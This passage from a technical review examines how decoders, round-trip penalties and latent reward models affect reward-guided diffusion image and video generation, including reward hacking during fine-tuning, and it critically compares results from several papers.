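| 150 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Between steps 50 and 150, ordinary gradient descent doubled the codes' distance from real data while the classifier's confidence rose by only 0.01. The decoder-based method needed more steps, but it reached nearly the same classifier confidence and produced records about eight times closer to real ones.

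That method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of

$$M = J_\mu^{\top}J_\mu + J_\sigma^{\top}J_\sigma.$$

Here $J_\mu$ describes how the decoder's output changes with the code, and $J_\sigma$ describes how its uncertainty changes. By design, the uncertainty grows with distance from the training codes, so the second term suppresses steps in directions where the uncertainty rises quickly. Without that term, a small step would move the output in the same direction as the orthogonal projection described earlier, though not necessarily by the same length.

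The advantage was much smaller on a set of credit records, where the distances after 100 steps were 0.026 and 0.021. The method also depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. According to the paper, existing ways of obtaining them work only in spaces with far fewer dimensions than Stable Diffusion's latent space.

### Measuring the gain in unfamiliar directions

Representation autoencoders, which use features from a pretrained vision network as latent codes, make these problems more severe and therefore easier to study. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called LV-RAE, which adds a small encoder to supply the fine detail that such features lack. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, its code has $16 \times 16 \times 768 = 196{,}608$ numbers, as many as the image itself. The code can therefore take a vast number of values that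 no real image produces.

In February 2026 they tested how decoder gain affects generated samples, using a toy problem with a known answer. They placed two-dimensional data in a latent space of $D$ dimensions and trained a small diffusion model there. They then converted the generated codes back to two dimensions with a decoder they had written by hand:

$$D(z) = P^{\top}z + \alpha\,W^{\top}\sin(U^{\top}z).$$

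The first term depends on the only two coordinates in which the data vary. The second responds to the other $D-2$ coordinates, with gain $\alpha$. $W$ is a fixed random matrix that mixes those responses into the two outputs.

With $\alpha = 0$, errors in the extra directions did not affect the decoder's output, and the samples kept the right shape in every latent space. With a larger $\alpha$, the samples spread away from the true shape, and the distortion increased with the number of dimensions. At 128 dimensions and high gain, the samples lost the shape.

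Liu and colleagues' explanation, that more dimensions give small errors more directions in which to add up, is incomplete. They shrank the entries of $W$ as the dimension grew, so errors of a fixed size per direction would cause the same average distortion in every space. The diffusion model must also have made larger errors in each direction. The experiment still shows that the same generated codes can look accurate or badly wrong depending only on the decoder.

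They then measured the sensitivity of the real LV-RAE decoder by adding random noise to the codes of real images. The table gives the PSNR of the reconstructions (higher is better).

| Decoder | No noise | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.32 | 17.72 | 13.68 |
| Fine-tuned on codes with noise of 0.1 | 25.45 | 23.56 | 19.98 |
| Fine-tuned on codes with random noise up to 0.2 | 30.91 | 23.78 | 21.61 |

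Adding noise of 0.1 to the codes multiplied the original decoder's squared error by about 29. It multiplied the error of the decoder fine-tuned on varied noise by only about 5, but that decoder's reconstructions from clean codes were slightly worse. Random noise is a milder test than guidance because it spreads over all directions, while a reward gradient repeatedly pushes a code in the directions that most affect the score.

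Adding noise to *generated* codes just before decoding them improved the images. FID fell as the noise increased to about 0.08, then rose slightly. Liu and colleagues found that the noise makes the decoded images smoother, which suppresses fine detail that the diffusion model got wrong. Images can therefore score as more realistic even though the noise has made their codes less accurate.

Sensitivity also matters in more conventional autoencoders. In *Dual-Manifold Variational Autoencoders*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) increased the number of channels in a standard image VAE from 32 to 64. The reconstruction FID improved from 0.26 to 0.17, but the FID of images from a diffusion model trained on the codes worsened from 10.59 to 17.24. They attribute this to generated codes drifting away from those of real images. The scores alone can't confirm that, because a more sensitive decoder would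 also make the same errors in the codes more visible in the images. Separating the two explanations requires keeping the codes fixed and changing the decoder.

### The same codes with a different decoder

Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, did exactly that. They start from an approximation for small errors. If a generated code differs from the correct code by $\delta$, the expected squared error in the image is about

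$$\operatorname{tr}(G\,C), \qquad G = J_D^{\top}J_D, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^{\top}\big].$$

$G$ describes how strongly the decoder responds to changes in each direction, and $C$ describes how large the code's errors are in each direction. The image degrades when both are large in the same direction. It can look fine despite large errors in the code if the decoder hardly responds to them.

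Du and colleagues made each code by averaging features from 23 layers of a vision network. A standard decoder trained on that average depends on all 23 layers. Leaving out a single early layer could reduce PSNR by 3 decibels, which doubles the squared error. So they trained another decoder, FuseReg, to reconstruct each image from the average of a random subset of the layers. They then generated 50,000 codes with one diffusion model and decoded them with both decoders.

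They tested the codes with and without internal guidance, which steers a diffusion model by exaggerating the difference between its final prediction and one from its middle layers. The second measure in the table averages FID-like distances computed with six vision networks.

| Generated codes | Measure (lower is better) | Standard decoder | FuseReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 layers, no guidance | FID | 3.01 | 2.21 |
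| 23 layers, no guidance | Six networks | 6.01 | 6.23 |
| 23 layers, internal guidance | FID | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 23 layers, internal guidance | Six networks | 3.06 | 3.49 |
| 7 layers, no guidance | FID | 27.73 | 1.92 |
| 7 layers, internal guidance | FID | 16.35 | 1.42 |

Without guidance, changing only the decoder lowered FID by more than a quarter. The last two rows show a harsher test, using codes from a diffusion model trained on an average of only 7 layers. The standard 23-layer decoder produced terrible images from these codes, while FuseReg decoded them almost as well as a decoder built for them. The codes were unfamiliar to the standard decoder but not to FuseReg, which had trained on averages of many subsets of layers, including subsets of 7.

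Under internal guidance, the two decoders reached the same FID on the 23-layer codes. Du and colleagues suggest that guidance brings these codes closer to those of real images, and that the remaining errors are mostly in directions that FuseReg's training does not cover. The code has 1,024 channels at each position in the image, but the differences among the 23 layers span at most 22 directions there.

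Training on random noise would not have given the same protection. The standard decoder had already trained with random noise added to its codes. In a separate test with shorter training, Du and colleagues compared FuseReg with a decoder that received Gaussian noise of the same average strength. When both reconstructed images from a single layer, FuseReg reached a PSNR of 24.13 and the other decoder reached 18.24. A decoder's tolerance for one kind of displacement is therefore weak evidence of its tolerance for another, including the kind that a reward gradient causes.

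The two measures of realism also disagree about FuseReg. On the 23-layer codes, its images had an equal or better FID than the standard decoder's but a slightly worse six-network distance. Du and colleagues also kept the standard decoder and trained a new diffusion model on the output of its first linear layer. This reduces the generated codes' errors in the directions to which that layer responds most strongly. With internal guidance, FID improved from 1.25 to 1.07 and the six-network distance from 3.06 to 2.30, whereas the more tolerant FuseReg decoder improved FID at most.

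A realism score for a latent model therefore depends on both the codes and the decoder. If guided images have a low FID, their codes may be close to those of real images, or the decoder may be turning unusual codes into ordinary-looking pictures. Bad images can also be the decoder's fault, as with the 7-layer codes, which produced good pictures with a suitable decoder. In Lee and Lee's comparison, DiT and SiT share an autoencoder, so the difference between them can't come from the decoder, but the comparison with pixel models doesn't have that control.

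Neither Liu and colleagues nor Du and colleagues tested reward guidance, so applying their findings to it is an inference. Internal guidance makes a model's output more typical, while a reward can push a code toward anything that scores well, even if it is atypical. So the FID gap that closed under internal guidance might stay open or widen under reward guidance.

### Penalizing the round trip

One way to keep guided codes familiar is to penalize those that change when the program decodes and re-encodes them. The idea comes from photo restoration with latent models. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* describes the difficulty it addresses. Many codes can decode to images that match the damaged photograph, and guidance may pull toward any of them while the diffusion model pulls toward a particular one. *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Provably via Posterior Sampling with Latent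 Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced a method called PSLD that adds a penalty to the guidance loss:

$$L\big(D(z)\big) + \gamma\,\lVert z - E(D(z))\rVert^2.$$

The program calculates this at the clean estimate $z = z_{0|t}$, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero for a fixed point, a code that the round trip returns unchanged.

In the example at the start of this section, suppose the encoder ignores the faint pattern, so $E(D(z)) = (z_1, 0)$. The penalty is then $\gamma z_2^2$, while the pattern adds $5z_2$ to the reward. With $\gamma = 1$, the best value of $z_2$ is 2.5, where the pattern still adds 12.5 to the reward. Making the reward ten times as strong raises the best value to 25. The penalty reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it, and its weight $\gamma$ has to increase with the strength of guidance.

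A fixed point can also be unrealistic. If the encoder recovers the correct $z_2$ from the pattern, the penalty is zero no matter how strong the pattern becomes. With the perfect autoencoder that He and colleagues assume in their proofs, the penalty would always be zero. Like MPGD-AE's filter, the penalty helps less as the autoencoder gets better at reproducing what it was not trained on.

When PSLD fills in a missing part of a photograph, the new part may not line up with its surroundings, even with the fixed-point penalty. PSLD therefore adds a "gluing" term that penalizes breaks at the edge of the missing area. This term relies on the known part of the photograph, so it has no obvious equivalent when guidance comes from an aesthetic rating or a classifier.

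### Hidden signals in generated images

Image generators trained to convert an image and then recover the original can do so in an unintended way. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) examined CycleGAN, which learns to convert images from one class to another without matched pairs of examples. One network, $F$, converts an image $x$ to the other class, and a second, $G$, converts it back. Training penalizes the difference between $G(F(x))$ and $x$, which is meant to make $F(x)$ preserve the visible content of $x$.

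The converted image often has to leave out details of the original, which should make it impossible to recover the original exactly. CycleGAN kept the round-trip error low by adding a nearly invisible high-frequency signal to the converted image, which still looked realistic. The signal encoded information about the original, and $G$ used it to reconstruct details that a viewer could not see in the converted image.

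*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* connects this with adversarial examples, because $F$ had in effect learned to produce them for $G$. It also found that the round-trip loss made CycleGAN especially vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

The CycleGAN case suggests that PSLD's penalty could fail in a similar way. But CycleGAN's two networks trained together and could develop a shared signal, whereas reward guidance keeps the encoder and decoder fixed and changes only the code. Guidance would therefore have to find a faint pattern to which the existing encoder and reward network already respond. Farid and colleagues' imperceptible latent changes show that a fixed decoder can produce patterns that affect a classifier. They do not show whether the encoder also preserves such patterns, which could be tested on finished images.

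### Checking a finished image

The simplest test is to re-encode a guided image and measure how far its code moves, $\lVert z - E(D(z))\rVert$. PSLD penalizes this same distance during guidance, and the test is more trustworthy if guidance did not minimize it. Codes of unguided images also move, because no autoencoder is perfect, so they provide a baseline if they come from the same model. If the codes of guided images move much farther, that would suggest guidance has reached codes the encoder does not produce.

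A second test scores the image again after the round trip, comparing $R(D(z))$ with $R(D(E(D(z))))$. It shows how much of the reward depends on details that the autoencoder fails to preserve. For the example code $(1,5)$, which had a score of 26, the results of both tests depend on how much of the pattern the encoder recovers:

| Encoder's treatment of the pattern | Code after the round trip | Movement of the code | Score after the round trip |
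|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | $(1, 0)$ | 5 | 1 |
| Recovers half | $(1, 2.5)$ | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Recovers all of it | $(1, 5)$ | 0 | 26 |

All three encoders reconstruct real images perfectly, because real images don't contain the pattern. Ordinary measures of reconstruction quality therefore can't show which row applies.

Rescoring can also give a false alarm. Autoencoders lose details such as small text and distant faces, so a reward that depends on them will fall even if guidance did not exploit the reward. Encoding and decoding real photographs with similarly high scores, using the same autoencoder, would show how large a drop to expect. Neither test can detect a pattern that survives the autoencoder, or a realistic image that the reward misjudges.

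The remaining check is to decode the guided code with a second decoder, as in Du and colleagues' experiment, and score both images. The second decoder has to accept the same codes, so the practical way to get one is to train or fine-tune a decoder with the encoder fixed. If the reward falls sharply or an object changes shape with the second decoder, the result depended on how the first decoder treated that code. This is a version of Notin and colleagues' uncertainty estimate that needs less compute because it uses two decoders instead of many.

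Agreement between the decoders is weaker evidence, because two decoders that learned from the same images and codes may respond to an unfamiliar code in the same way, and both may reproduce the pattern that raised the reward. A second decoder that is much more tolerant could make a displaced code look better, as FuseReg did with the 7-layer codes, so the useful comparison is how much the images and their rewards differ, not which image looks better. Two decoders never agree exactly, so their difference on ordinary unguided codes is again the baseline.

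## Does it matter whether the reward scores the image or the latent code?

Most of the methods described so far score a decoded image, so the reward gradient must pass through the decoder to reach the latent code. A latent reward model scores the code directly. The decoder still produces the final image, but it doesn't affect the gradient.

Most published work on latent reward models uses them for fine-tuning, which changes the diffusion model's weights, rather than for guidance. The experiments below use fine-tuning unless noted otherwise.

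### What changes without the decoder

The gradient of an image reward $R$ with respect to the latent code is $J_D^{\top}\nabla_x R$, so it depends on the decoder gain. The gradient of a latent reward $r(z)$ is $\nabla_z r$.

A latent reward can rise through changes to the code that have no effect on the image. In the earlier example of a code $(z_1, z_2)$ whose second number produces only a faint pattern, the image reward had the gradient $(1,5)$. The latent reward $z_1 + 5z_2$ has the same gradient. If the decoder ignored $z_2$ completely, the image reward's gradient would become $(1,0)$, but the latent reward's would still be $(1,5)$. Training the latent reward on real codes would not correct the 5, because those codes all have $z_2 = 0$.

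Scoring the latent code uses less memory. In *DOLLAR*, Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that the backward pass for scoring one video took more than 90 gigabytes with the image rewards HPSv2 or PickScore, and 26 megabytes with a latent reward that also took the prompt into account. Much of this saving comes from the latent reward's smaller network, which has 0.76 million parameters instead of 632 million.

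In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared larger networks called critics, which they trained to predict the finished sample's reward from a half-finished one. Computing these predictions took 10 seconds with a latent critic and 28 to 35 seconds with critics that scored decoded images.

### How latent reward models are trained

One method is to imitate an existing reward. Ding and colleagues decode real and generated codes, score the results with the existing reward $R$, and train a small network $r_\phi$ to minimize

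$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(R(D(z)) - r_\phi(z)\big)^2\big].$$

The decoder and $R$ only run forward, so $R$ doesn't have to be differentiable.

Another method turns the diffusion model into the reward, since it can already process noisy codes. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) encodes images that people have compared, adds noise at a random level, and trains the diffusion network to predict which image people preferred, while keeping the encoder frozen. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* also freezes the diffusion network and trains only a small side network that uses its features. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) also builds its reward from a diffusion model, instead of the vision-language models that many image rewards use.

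Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, built a latent reward from the first 8 of 40 blocks of Wan2.1-14B, a video model with 14 billion parameters. Professional annotators judged whether the motion in about 24,000 generated videos was acceptable. The latent reward agreed with them on 84.2% of test videos, compared with 78.8% for VideoAlign, which scores decoded frames. But VideoAlign had not been trained on these labels.

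These methods need scores for unfinished samples, but people judge only finished ones. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) adds the same noise to both videos in a pair and assumes the preference still holds. *LatSearch* (2026) scores the finished video and credits part of that score to each intermediate code. It uses the latent reward to search among candidate samples.

### Fine-tuning against a fixed latent reward

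In *CORE* (September 2026), Su, Han and colleagues showed that optimizing against a latent reward can go badly wrong. They fine-tuned Wan2.1-1.3B, a smaller text-to-video model, to raise the score of its half-denoised codes. A small network, the reward head, computed this score from features in the video model's eighth block. They trained the head on pairs of better and worse videos, then froze it.

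When the reward was the only training signal, it reached about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos began to blur by step 15, had grid-like artifacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100.

In a second run, they added an anchor to real data by continuing to train the model on real videos with its ordinary loss. The damage was slower:

| Step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Score of generated codes | Score of real codes |
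|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 | 0.666 | 0.551 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 | 0.753 | 0.554 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 | 0.781 | 0.540 |

Dynamic degree is the percentage of videos with noticeable motion, so the number of such videos fell from 49 to 20 out of 72. Subject consistency rose because a subject that doesn't move looks the same in every frame.

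Su and colleagues call this latent reward hacking. They argue that the video model soon produces codes unlike any in the reward's training data, where high scores no longer indicate quality. In the reward's feature space, real and generated codes formed almost completely separate groups, and only 1.3% of a code's nearest neighbors came from the other group. But generated codes already scored higher than real ones before fine-tuning (0.666 versus 0.551), so optimization widened an existing gap.

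The paper's figures for the anchored run are inconsistent. Two other tables report a dynamic degree of 67 or 68 and an imaging quality of 60.0 at step 500 with a fixed reward, which would mean that the images deteriorated but the motion did not. A plot of an anchored run shows no clear rise in reward over 2,500 updates. The collapse without an anchor is therefore better supported.

### Does the decoder shield the reward?

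Su and colleagues give three reasons why latent rewards are easy to exploit. Latent codes are continuous, so small changes can move the score. The gradient passes through only one denoising step. And the reward is "unshielded", because it receives the video model's codes without a decoder in between.

They don't test the third reason. All their own runs use latent rewards, and a test would require a matched run with the same video model and anchor, in which a reward trained on the same preferences scored decoded videos.

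Their design adds another possible cause, because the reward head uses features from the video model's own network, which fine-tuning changes. If the fixed-reward runs shared that network, the reward could rise because its features had changed, even with the head frozen. Guidance during sampling can't cause this because it doesn't change any weights.

The toy example supports a limited version of the claim. A decoder blocks changes it ignores, but those changes can't damage the picture either. The damage in these videos was visible, so at least some of the harmful changes passed through the decoder. But the reward scored half-denoised codes, so a change that was harmless at that stage could still have disrupted later steps.

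The closest test to a matched comparison suggests the opposite. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, trained a fast version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to maximize several image rewards. They trained it once with the gradient passing through the decoder and once with a latent reward that imitated the image reward. The table shows results for images generated in four steps, with HPSv2.1 scores measured on photographic prompts.

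| Training | HPSv2.1 (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 19.17 | 19.05 |
| ImageReward, through the decoder | 31.83 | 42.69 |
| ImageReward, latent imitation | 26.72 | 17.20 |
| HPSv2.1, through the decoder | 34.84 | 25.11 |
| HPSv2.1, latent imitation | 27.49 | 17.52 |

Optimizing ImageReward through the decoder covered the images in high-frequency noise, so the decoder did not prevent the optimization from exploiting the reward. Using the latent imitation of ImageReward removed the noise. The noisy images' HPSv2.1 score still rose, and Li and colleagues suspect that HPSv2.1 misses such noise because it shrinks images before scoring them.

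The latent version also raised HPSv2.1 only about 60% as much, so part of its advantage may come from weaker optimization. And Li and colleagues kept retraining the latent reward to match ImageReward on the model's latest images, whereas the reward that failed in *CORE* stayed fixed. Their result therefore doesn't show that a fixed latent reward is safer than an image reward.

Liang and colleagues also found exploitation with a critic that works on latent codes but learns to predict a reward computed from decoded images. When they fine-tuned a model on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects appear, the objects were correct but the backgrounds became simple or disappeared. A penalty for moving away from the original model slowed this, but at similar rewards, images had similar flaws with and without the penalty. Adding HPSv2.1 as a second reward gave richer scenes and delayed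 the problem but didn't eliminate it.

### Retraining the reward alongside the generator

Su and colleagues' remedy is to keep updating the reward as the video model changes. In each round, the program generates new videos and updates the reward head ten times, then updates the video model once. Let $\ell$ be the head's raw score, $\hat z$ a generated code, and $z^+$ and $z^-$ the codes of a better and a worse real video, all with the same amount of noise. The head minimizes

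$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\ell(\hat z)-\ell(z^+)}\big) + \tfrac12\log\!\big(1+e^{\ell(z^-)-\ell(z^+)}\big).$$

The first term trains the reward model to score good real videos above generated ones. Alone, this term would reward anything that looked real, so the second term trains the model to distinguish good real videos from bad ones.

The video model's loss has a limit built in:

$$\max\big(0,\;\ell(z^+)-\ell(\hat z)\big).$$

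The reward stops contributing to an update once the generated code scores as high as the real video for the same prompt, which happened on 44% of the updates. The ordinary training loss also keeps the model close to real data, as does the kernel anchor, which pulls the features of each generated code toward those of the matching real video.

Retraining alone did not prevent the failure. Without the limit and the kernel anchor, dynamic degree rose to 89.67 at step 300 and then fell to 19.44 by step 750. After 100 updates from the same starting point, dynamic degree was 56.94 with training toward a fixed high score and 69.44 with the limited loss, close to the original model's 68.06. The kernel anchor added 12 to 15 points.

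The full method reached a dynamic degree of 86.72. Its total score rose from 83.96 to 84.92 on VBench, a benchmark for generated video, and from 56.3 to 58.0 on the newer VBench-2.0. Imaging quality fell from 67.91 to 64.40, almost as low as in the run that *CORE* presents as hacked. Su and colleagues attribute the extra motion to the kernel anchor, which makes the model copy the movement in real videos, so the improvement in motion is weak evidence that the retrained reward measured quality better.

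The headline result is also hard to reconcile with the appendix, which lists two runs with the same combination of losses at step 600. Their imaging quality was 61.2 and 61.5. Their averages over the six measures of video quality were 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the original model's 81.4, whereas the main text reports an average of 84.05 for the method.

### A fixed latent reward that increased motion

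Ten months earlier, Mi and colleagues had fine-tuned Wan2.1-14B against a fixed latent reward, with the opposite effect on motion. They also alternated reward updates with ordinary training on real videos. On their own 100 test prompts, dynamic degree rose from 22 to 68, and the share of frames without detected anatomical errors rose from 84.2% to 94.7%. Training on real videos without any reward had already raised dynamic degree to 44, so the reward accounts for about half the increase in dynamic degree.

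Their reward may have lasted longer because it was trained on videos from the same family of models, which annotators had labeled specifically for motion quality. Such a reward covers more of what the model is likely to produce, but it is less accurate on videos from other models. On videos from two other generators, it was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 85.6% for a reward trained on videos from those generators. The model was also about ten times larger than the one in *CORE*, so the quality of the labels may not explain the whole difference.

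Mi and colleagues included a run with an image reward, and its dynamic degree reached only 38. But that run decoded only the first frame of each video and scored it with PickScore, which can't measure motion. Decoding all 81 frames exceeded the available memory. The latent reward scored every frame and still took less time per update, 51 seconds compared with 72 for the image reward.

### Latent rewards during sampling

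*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* uses a latent reward for guidance. Its model predicts a velocity $v$ that points from the video toward noise, with $t$ running from 0 (video) to 1 (noise). Guidance changes the velocity to

$$\tilde v = v - w\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla_{z_t} r(z_t, t),$$

where $w$ sets the strength. The fraction is 9 at $t=0.9$ and 0.11 at $t=0.1$, so guidance acts mainly on very noisy codes.

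The reward therefore has to work on noisy codes. With a reward trained on them, guided videos beat unguided ones on motion quality 74.6% of the time. Training the reward only on clean codes lowered that to 38.6%, worse than no guidance. Scoring the clean estimate instead produced unusable videos.

A separate reward model, which scores decoded frames, decided these comparisons. It also showed what happens when guidance leaves something out:

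| Guided toward | Wins on visual quality | Wins on motion quality | Wins on matching the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the prompt | 60.6% | 46.5% | 70.4% |
| Visual and motion quality, equally | 86.4% | 93.2% | 26.7% |

The gains remained after decoding, so they did not come only from latent changes that have no effect on the decoded video. But guidance toward visual and motion quality made videos follow their prompts much less closely, and measuring those two qualities alone would not have revealed this.

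Liang and colleagues also reused their critic to guide image models they had already fine-tuned. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, one guided image scored higher on HPSv2.1 than the best of several unguided ones. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it scored lower than the best of several, though still above an ordinary sample. HPSv2.1 scored the decoded images, so this test would reveal codes that only the critic overrated, but not images overrated by HPSv2.1, the reward the critic had learned to predict.

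The speed of the collapse in *CORE* doesn't show how many guidance steps are safe. Fine-tuning stores each error in the weights, where it affects every later video, whereas guidance starts afresh with each sample. The unchanged diffusion model also keeps pulling the sample toward realistic codes, much as the anchor does in fine-tuning. But guidance changes the code directly, so one large step could move it outside the latent reward's training data.

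The limit on the reward would be easy to adapt. Guidance could stop once a code scores as high as real videos usually do at the same noise level. Retraining the reward is harder to adapt because the diffusion model doesn't change, but developers could have people or a separate reward score guided samples, then retrain the reward on those scores. Su and colleagues tested neither idea during sampling. Checking the decoded result with a second reward is simpler and needs no backward pass through the decoder.
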